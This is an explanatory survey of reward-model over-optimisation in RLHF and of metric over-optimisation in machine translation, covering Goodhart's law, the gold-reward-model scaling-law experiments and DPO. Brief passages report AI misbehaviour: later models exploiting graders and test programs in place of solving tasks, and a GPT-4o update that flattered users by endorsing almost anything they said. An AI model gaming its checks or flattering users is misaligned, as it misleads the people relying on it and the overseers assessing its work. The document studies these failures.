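# Over-optimisation of Reward Models in RLHF and of Metrics in Machine Translation

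## Reward models, translation metrics and Goodhart's law

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people will like a piece of text. Developers train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model because people cannot judge every answer the language model writes during training. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, which is the quality people care about. Over-optimisation occurs when training goes so far that the true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising.

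Machine translation researchers have long compared systems with automatic metrics, and the best of these are now neural networks that predict human ratings. When developers use such a metric to train a translation system or to choose among its outputs, it plays the same role as a reward model and can be over-optimised in the same way.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general requests and introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

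The developers start with a language model that can predict the next word of ordinary text, and fine-tune it on answers written by people. The result is the starting policy, where "policy" is the usual word for a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Labellers then compare responses. Stiennon and colleagues showed them two summaries at a time and collected about 65,000 comparisons. For InstructGPT, the labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which is quicker because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The usual reason for collecting comparisons rather than more written answers, given by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or harmlessness.

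The reward model comes next. It is normally a language model whose final layer, the one that predicts words, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it assigns to response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers response a to response b:

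P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If a is the response that the labeller chose, training adjusts the network so as to minimise the average, over all the comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen response's relative score falls. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change it, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention, and in InstructGPT the labellers' own demonstrations have an average reward of zero.

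The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not used about 70% of the time. On ordinary text, then, the models agreed with a person almost as often as another person did. Their mistakes were systematic, however. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues gave the improved version the higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges chose it about three-quarters of the time. In roughly two cases out of five, the same model gave a post's title a higher score when it was written twice than when it was written once. Such mistakes matter little while the model only ranks ordinary summaries, but much more once an optimiser is searching for high scores.

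That search is the last step, and there are two common ways to do it. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the weights. It takes more compute each time someone uses the model, but it needs no training, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

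### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers who study over-optimisation need some measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π₀. If π produces only the best thousandth of π₀'s responses, in the same relative proportions as before, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

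There is a practical reason for watching this number. A reward model learns from text that resembles the starting policy's output, and its scores deserve less trust the further the new policy strays from that. Stiennon and colleagues accordingly subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They mention a second benefit, which is that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, add that a small divergence implies that the model has largely kept its earlier abilities.

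The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and these ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting policy.

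Researchers commonly use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model. It gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 5.2 for n = 512 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so even an enormous sample produces only a modest divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be far above the true value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if best-of-n always returns the good one, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when no response is likely enough to appear twice among the n samples, which is usually the case for long free-form answers.

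KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but a poor basis for comparing methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, and those changes still add to the divergence.

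### How translations get their scores

The final authority on a translation is a careful human reader, and most evidence about metrics comes from ratings that the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects at its annual competitions. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes two protocols. In the older one, direct assessment, a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. In the other, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. The in-house formula in *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 10 for a critical error, and the same total lowers the score more in a short sentence than in a long one. Other organisations choose their own weights. In error span annotation (ESA), a more recent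 protocol, raters highlight the errors and then give an overall score.

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic metrics for most of their daily work. The older metrics measure overlap with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two translations share, and chrF counts shared runs of characters. These metrics need little compute and are easy to inspect, but they give good paraphrases low scores. If the reference has "the committee postponed the vote", then "the panel put off the ballot" scores almost zero. *xCOMET* (2023) notes that BLEU and chrF remain very popular despite evidence that they do not consistently agree with human judgements, particularly MQM judgements.

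Learned metrics replace the counting rule with a network trained on human ratings. COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, uses a multilingual language model to convert the source sentence, the candidate translation and the reference into vectors. It then computes how the candidate's vector differs from the other two and feeds the result to a small network that outputs one number. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the human score. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) uses only the reference and the candidate. Its designers worried that ratings of 2015 systems might be a poor guide to the best systems of 2019, so they first trained it on some 6.5 million artificially altered sentences to give it more varied examples. Google's MetricX is a later learned metric.

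COMET agrees with human raters more often than BLEU, which measures word overlap. On English-to-German translations from the 2019 WMT competition, BLEU ranked a pair of translations in the same order as the raters about 62% of the time, while the best version of COMET did so about 71% of the time. These percentages are converted from the rank correlations reported by Rei and colleagues. English-to-German was that version's weakest result among eight language pairs with English as the source. Its 71% is similar to the accuracy of the InstructGPT reward models, but the comparison favours COMET somewhat because the WMT data leave out pairs that the raters scored nearly alike.

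Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that the QE version of COMET is the same kind of model with the reference removed from its input. It can therefore be used on new text that has no human translation, and so inside a working translation system. General-purpose language models can also judge translations when they are given the source and the translation and prompted for a score or a list of errors.

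### The same kind of object

Learned metrics and reward models are built in nearly the same way. Each uses a pretrained language model to turn text into a vector of features, then fits a function from those features to human judgements. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model with a linear final layer amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. BLEURT, which also has a linear final layer, is a least-squares regression on a single feature vector. The regressions differ because the reward model is trained on comparisons and BLEURT on numerical ratings. But metrics can be trained on comparisons too. Rei and colleagues trained one version of COMET on pairs in which raters had scored one translation above the other, pulling the better translation's vector closer to the source and the reference than the worse one's. This is the version that had the 71%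 agreement mentioned above.

A more substantial difference is that a metric such as BLEURT compares a translation with a reference written by a competent person, while a reward model usually has no reference. Quality estimation (QE) metrics don't use a reference either, which makes them the metrics most similar to reward models. Both take an input and a response and return a number.

Reward models and translation metrics are also used in similar ways. Stiennon and colleagues listed machine translation as a possible application of their method, and a translation system that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest QE score is performing best-of-n sampling. Developers can also train on the metric directly, or use it to choose the candidate that agrees best with the others (minimum Bayes risk decoding). In each case, a regression fitted to judgements of existing text determines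 what new text the system produces.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law, the general principle behind both problems, dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and its spread to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons.

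**Regressional.** The proxy equals the true objective plus some error, and selecting for a high proxy also selects for a favourable error. Take the highest-scoring of a hundred summaries: it probably is a good one, but it probably also benefited from a mistake by the scorer. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is the gain in the proxy multiplied by

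variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Quality still rises whenever the proxy does, so regressional error of this simple kind makes the real gain smaller than the proxy suggests but cannot by itself make the text worse.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes the text into a region where the old relation between proxy and quality no longer holds. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the policy may produce answers far longer than any in that data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the extremal and regressional variants to that between extrapolation and interpolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply. In machine translation,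 COMET was trained mostly on valid translations, and Zouhar and colleagues tested it on invalid ones. Chinese sentences submitted as Russian translations averaged 0.54, above the 0.46 average for fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source. On German-to-English, the QE version gave an empty line a higher score than a real system's translation in 8 of 550 cases.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy and the objective are correlated, but optimisation raises the proxy without acting on the cause of the correlation. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

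**Adversarial** over-optimisation occurs when an agent with its own aims exploits the proxy, as when a competitor tunes a translation system to the metric the organisers have announced. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, describes later models that exploit graders and test programs instead of solving the task.

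*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that its regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because a regressional gap is compatible with steady improvement. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) instead distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common enough, the texts with the very highest scores will mostly be ones whose scores are badly wrong.

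### Over-optimisation, overfitting and the harmless gap

It is easy to confuse over-optimisation with two other things that happen when a model trains against a score. They differ in what becomes of the proxy on new prompts and in what becomes of true quality as training continues:

| | Proxy score on training prompts | Proxy score on new prompts | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | rises | falls | falls |
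| Harmless gap | rises | rises | rises, but by less than the proxy predicts |
| Over-optimisation | rises | rises | stops rising, then falls |

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples, and developers usually detect this by testing it on held-out examples. That test does not detect over-optimisation because, as Lambert explains, the over-optimised policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, and the fault lies in what the reward measures. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. The two accounts are compatible if one distinguishes the policy from the reward model. The policy generalises well enough to new prompts, but the reward model may have overfitted the comparisons it was trained on, which is one way the proxy can go wrong.

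A gap between metric and human scores can be harmless, though it looks much like the start of over-optimisation. If a metric rises by ten points where human raters find an improvement of six, the metric overstates the gain, but the system is still better and its developers were right to change it. Showing over-optimisation in the strict sense requires measuring true quality at several strengths of optimisation and finding a peak between the weakest and the strongest, so a single comparison of proxy and human scores is not enough.

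Ordinary checks may give little warning of over-optimisation, as an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during training. The new model endorsed almost anything users told it. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt off", but no test measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. Part of the problem was the human ratings themselves, since people approved of answers that did not serve them well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation can also come from this gap between what labellers choose and what they want, but their experiment does not capture it.

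## The gold reward model experiment

Locating the peak in true quality would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated the scores from this gold reward model as the true quality of a response and used them to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

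### How the experiment worked

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses to the InstructGPT prompts and used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

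Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers optimised it either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, usually with no KL penalty. They shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's average score was 0, and they scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

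Measuring best-of-n directly wastes most of the samples when n is large, because each batch of n responses yields only one winner, the response with the highest proxy score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, describes a better estimator, which Gao and colleagues used. The researcher draws N responses, ranks them by proxy score and averages the winner's gold score over every possible group of n. With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the top one wins three. The estimated gold score of best-of-2 is therefore a weighted average of the four gold scores, with weights 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same four responses can be used to estimate best-of-n for every n up to 4.

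### The two laws

Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For a small change to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. They explained in a forum discussion that they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had.

If R(d) is the average gold score at distance d, the curves that fitted best were

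best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and fitted separately for each method and each proxy. In both formulas, a controls the early gain, and b how quickly the gain turns into a loss.

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

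For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, and the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b exp(a/b − 1).

Past the peak, both formulas eventually return to zero, where the optimised policy is no better than the initial policy. The best-of-n formula reaches zero at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula reaches zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

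### From samples to nats

The formula that converts n into a KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, has a short derivation. Rank all the responses that the starting policy could write by proxy score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. For one random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density is n uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm:

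KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the winner of n draws. The derivation treats responses as a continuum, so no two draws are the same. Beirami and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the highest probability of any single response. At n = 60,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response has a probability above about one in 70 billion.

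For example, with the made-up coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

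With these coefficients, ten samples achieve almost three-quarters of the greatest possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only about 7% of it. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples. Over-optimisation by best-of-n is therefore easy to miss and, at any practical n, fairly mild. It also doesn't show in the proxy score. Beirami and colleagues show that the proxy scores the best of n responses above a fresh draw with probability at most n/(n + 1). This bound is already 99% at n = 100, and it keeps rising towards 100% while the gold score falls.

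In the reinforcement learning law, the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small improvements in the proxy can move it a long way. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, again as an illustration, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Cutting b by a fifth, to 0.4, moves it to 20 nats. The same proportional cut in the best-of-n example moves the peak from 6.25 nats to 9.8.

### How well the laws predict

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying various forms on their data, which normally calls for caution because a flexible enough search will find something that fits. For best-of-n, however, they chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well.

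The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the later part, but they had seen the later data when they chose the formula. The formula is also wrong near the starting point, where it has an infinite slope. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but made the extrapolations much worse. A power law also fitted, but it needed a third coefficient, and the best fits had such small exponents that the curve was nearly logarithmic. The formula therefore summarises the curves well over the range tested, but there is no theory behind the logarithm.

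The proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores. They rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit well enough to extrapolate. This limits the practical use of the laws, because a developer training a real system sees only the proxy score and cannot fit a and b without true quality scores.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

With the amount of data held constant, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so one could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size from the results for other sizes. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every proxy, and larger proxies differed only in having a smaller b. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, since simple Gaussian error could not produce a decline.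 If they are right, larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar text.

More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than random guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The number of distinct comparisons mattered, not the amount of training. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on new pairs. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684 but did not change the gold score after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons than smaller ones to do clearly better than guessing. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and the researchers suspected that it might be a quirk of their setup.

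"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested whether two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If so, developers could use the loss to compare proxies' robustness without optimising against them. The results gave only weak support for this hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy over-optimised about as much as the smaller one, although a more capable language model might be expected to be better at finding the proxy's mistakes. Both peaked in gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Gao and colleagues suggest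 that it may simply be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations, and no stronger as an optimiser. Because they tested only two sizes, it would be unwise to extend this result to much more capable models, particularly ones that can exploit a grader deliberately.

### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and its gold score starts to decline at a higher divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because it only selects from responses that policy wrote. PPO builds each step on the previous one, so its changes accumulate. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

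OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. Nats are not comparable between methods, so this does not make PPO as strong an optimiser as best-of-60,000. The bound proved by Beirami and colleagues means that best-of-n may achieve the same gain with even less divergence than the published curves imply.

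PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence. For the same rise in the proxy score, PPO at first raised the gold score less than best-of-n did, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy score is therefore a better scale than KL divergence for comparing optimisers, though an imperfect one.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

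Gao and colleagues also tested several strengths of KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same as without the penalty. Running PPO without a penalty and stopping sooner would have given the same result.

At a given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones, but not higher gold scores. A commenter on the forum post by Gao and colleagues found this surprising, since it means that the penalty resembles early stopping only in its effect on the gold score. A developer who sees only the proxy score would therefore think that the penalty had improved the policy, when it had only widened the gap between the two scores.

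The researchers had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, and they had mostly left PPO's at their defaults. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit slows the drift from the starting policy too, and it seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain. The experiment therefore does not prove that KL penalties are useless, but it does give good reason to doubt that they make the proxy any more trustworthy. They may only limit how long the policy can exploit it. A penalty, like a stopping rule, helps only if the developer sets it near the right point, which depends on the unseen true score.

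### Starting again with a new proxy

Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. Suppose that a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy for each. If a and b are the same at every stage and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

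R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k).

The advantage over a single run is b d log k. Retraining helps by resetting the part of the error that b measures. It does not reduce the part that lowers a, such as ordinary noise in the proxy, which recurs with every new reward model.

These assumptions are optimistic because they make the distance to the peak and its height both proportional to k, so a hundred rounds of retraining would give a hundred times the gain. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short, but they did not test how short that is.

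### Methods with no separate reward model

The decline might seem to depend on having a separate reward model to exploit. Many developers now use methods without one, of which the best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its starting point is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

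DPO substitutes this expression into the usual loss for training a reward model on comparisons. The loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The resulting loss trains the policy directly, with the policy in effect acting as its own reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs here too. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. They tried seven values of β for each. They measured quality by the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's summary. This share rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint on divergence was loose, most models did best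 within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the general shape of the curve, a rise followed by a fall, but do not distinguish between the reinforcement learning and best-of-n formulas.

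Model size had a larger effect for Rafailov and colleagues than for Gao and colleagues. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The two findings need not conflict, because Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy and kept the proxy fixed, whereas in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models are less prone to over-optimisation. Another difference is harder to reconcile. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no useful relation between how accurately the implicit reward predicted human preferences and how good the summaries were. This is evidence against using the loss on held-out comparisons to detect over-optimisation.

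Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO over-optimises, even though it never scores new responses during training, because the comparisons leave the policy underdetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, and the dataset might compare the first two twice, with each winning once. If the starting policy gives those two equal probability, any new policy that also does so minimises the loss. A policy that gives each of them 50% is optimal, and so is one that gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on the third response, which never appears in the data. Real prompts have an astronomical number of possible responses that are absent from the data. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, the researchers confirmed that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that the data did not contain.

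### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the amount of preference data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the greatest divergence the developer allows, they found that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

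√(min(log M, K)).

They began with a simplified theory. It assumes a large pool of possible responses whose true qualities are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, which represents how informative comparisons on one prompt are about another. The greatest possible gain is then about the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(pM)).

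Both limits follow from the fact that the best of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K responses, which gives the first limit. For the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so no method of using them can do better than picking the best of about 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit, and proved that the same growth law holds when the labels are noisy.

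To test the law, they repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The results were similar when they instead reweighted the same responses to imitate KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

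The experiment establishes that the benefit of extra data grows very slowly, but it is less decisive about the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 99.2% for √(log M), and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so ten data points can hardly separate them. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better, by a small but statistically significant margin. The amount of data was also confounded with training time. Each proxy went through its data once, in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset gave the network one update and the largest gave it 500. Gao and colleagues had tested the two factors separately.

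Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget near log(pM). A smaller budget would forgo gains that the data can support, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget would be 12.6 nats if p were 1 and 5.7 nats if p were one in a thousand. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the researchers call it a stylised quantity, so the formula is more useful for deciding how to change a budget than for choosing one. Ten times as much data, for example, justifies about 2.3 more nats.

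This advice rests more on the theory than on the experiment, which tested how the peak gain depends on M but not whether the best K follows log(pM). With 8,192 responses per prompt, neither method could have gone beyond about 9 nats. The theory doesn't include over-optimisation either. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of true quality given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected quality, and the gain levels off. A real reward model is not the best possible estimate, and the laws of Gao and colleagues describe what happens when developers optimise one beyond the point where the theoretical gain levels off.

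### What a gold model cannot show

The proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so they also learn its mistakes. Suppose the gold model overrates long answers. Its labels will favour length, the proxies will acquire the same bias, and the optimised policy will write longer and longer answers. Both scores will rise, so the experiment would count this as an improvement. In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues therefore say that the method can give only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. If the proxy were a perfect copy of the gold model, the measured gap would be zero, but the policy could still exploit every error they share.

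Shared architecture adds to the problem. The gold model, the proxies and the policies in the 2022 experiment were all versions of GPT-3, and networks with similar designs and training are likely to misjudge some of the same texts, regardless of the labels.

One of the paper's own examples shows how far the gold score can be from good judgement. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the best of n answers:

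| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly gives the tornado a low score, unlike the proxy. But it also scores the pothole above the sponge, which is the answer to the riddle. Its scores therefore rank best-of-30,000 above best-of-10, though any person would disagree. Gao and colleagues warn that results for single questions are much noisier than averages over many, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are.

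Their phrase "lower bound" is still a little too strong. At high divergence the policy writes text unlike anything in the gold model's training data as well, and the gold model may underrate some unusual responses that people would like. The measured decline would then be too large. Errors that the two models share seem more serious, because optimisation favours responses that the proxy overrates but does not similarly favour responses that only the gold model underrates. This is only likely, and the experiment cannot confirm it.

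The 2022 labels were also cleaner than human ones, because the gold model labels consistently while human labellers often disagree with one another. Other researchers have since added noise to the labels when using the same setup to test ensembles of reward models. Aouad and colleagues also ran a noisy version, in which about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The peak gold score still grew with the data in much the same way, though the fit was looser. They also used different model families for the gold model and the proxies, which removes one source of shared error. Neither change corrects mistakes that the gold model makes consistently. Random noise averages out as the number of comparisons grows, but the proxy learns consistent mistakes more thoroughly.

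## Over-optimisation checked by people and by stronger judges

The gold-model experiments used one reward model to check another, so the decline they found might be a result of that design. But an experiment two years earlier found the same rise and fall with human judges.

### Summaries pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the starting point and others moved far away. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The researchers could then compare the labellers' actual preferences with those that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the reward model's scores.

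With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, their preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with their preference, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. The experiment covers only one reward model and one task, so it confirms the general shape of the gold-model curves but not their formulas.

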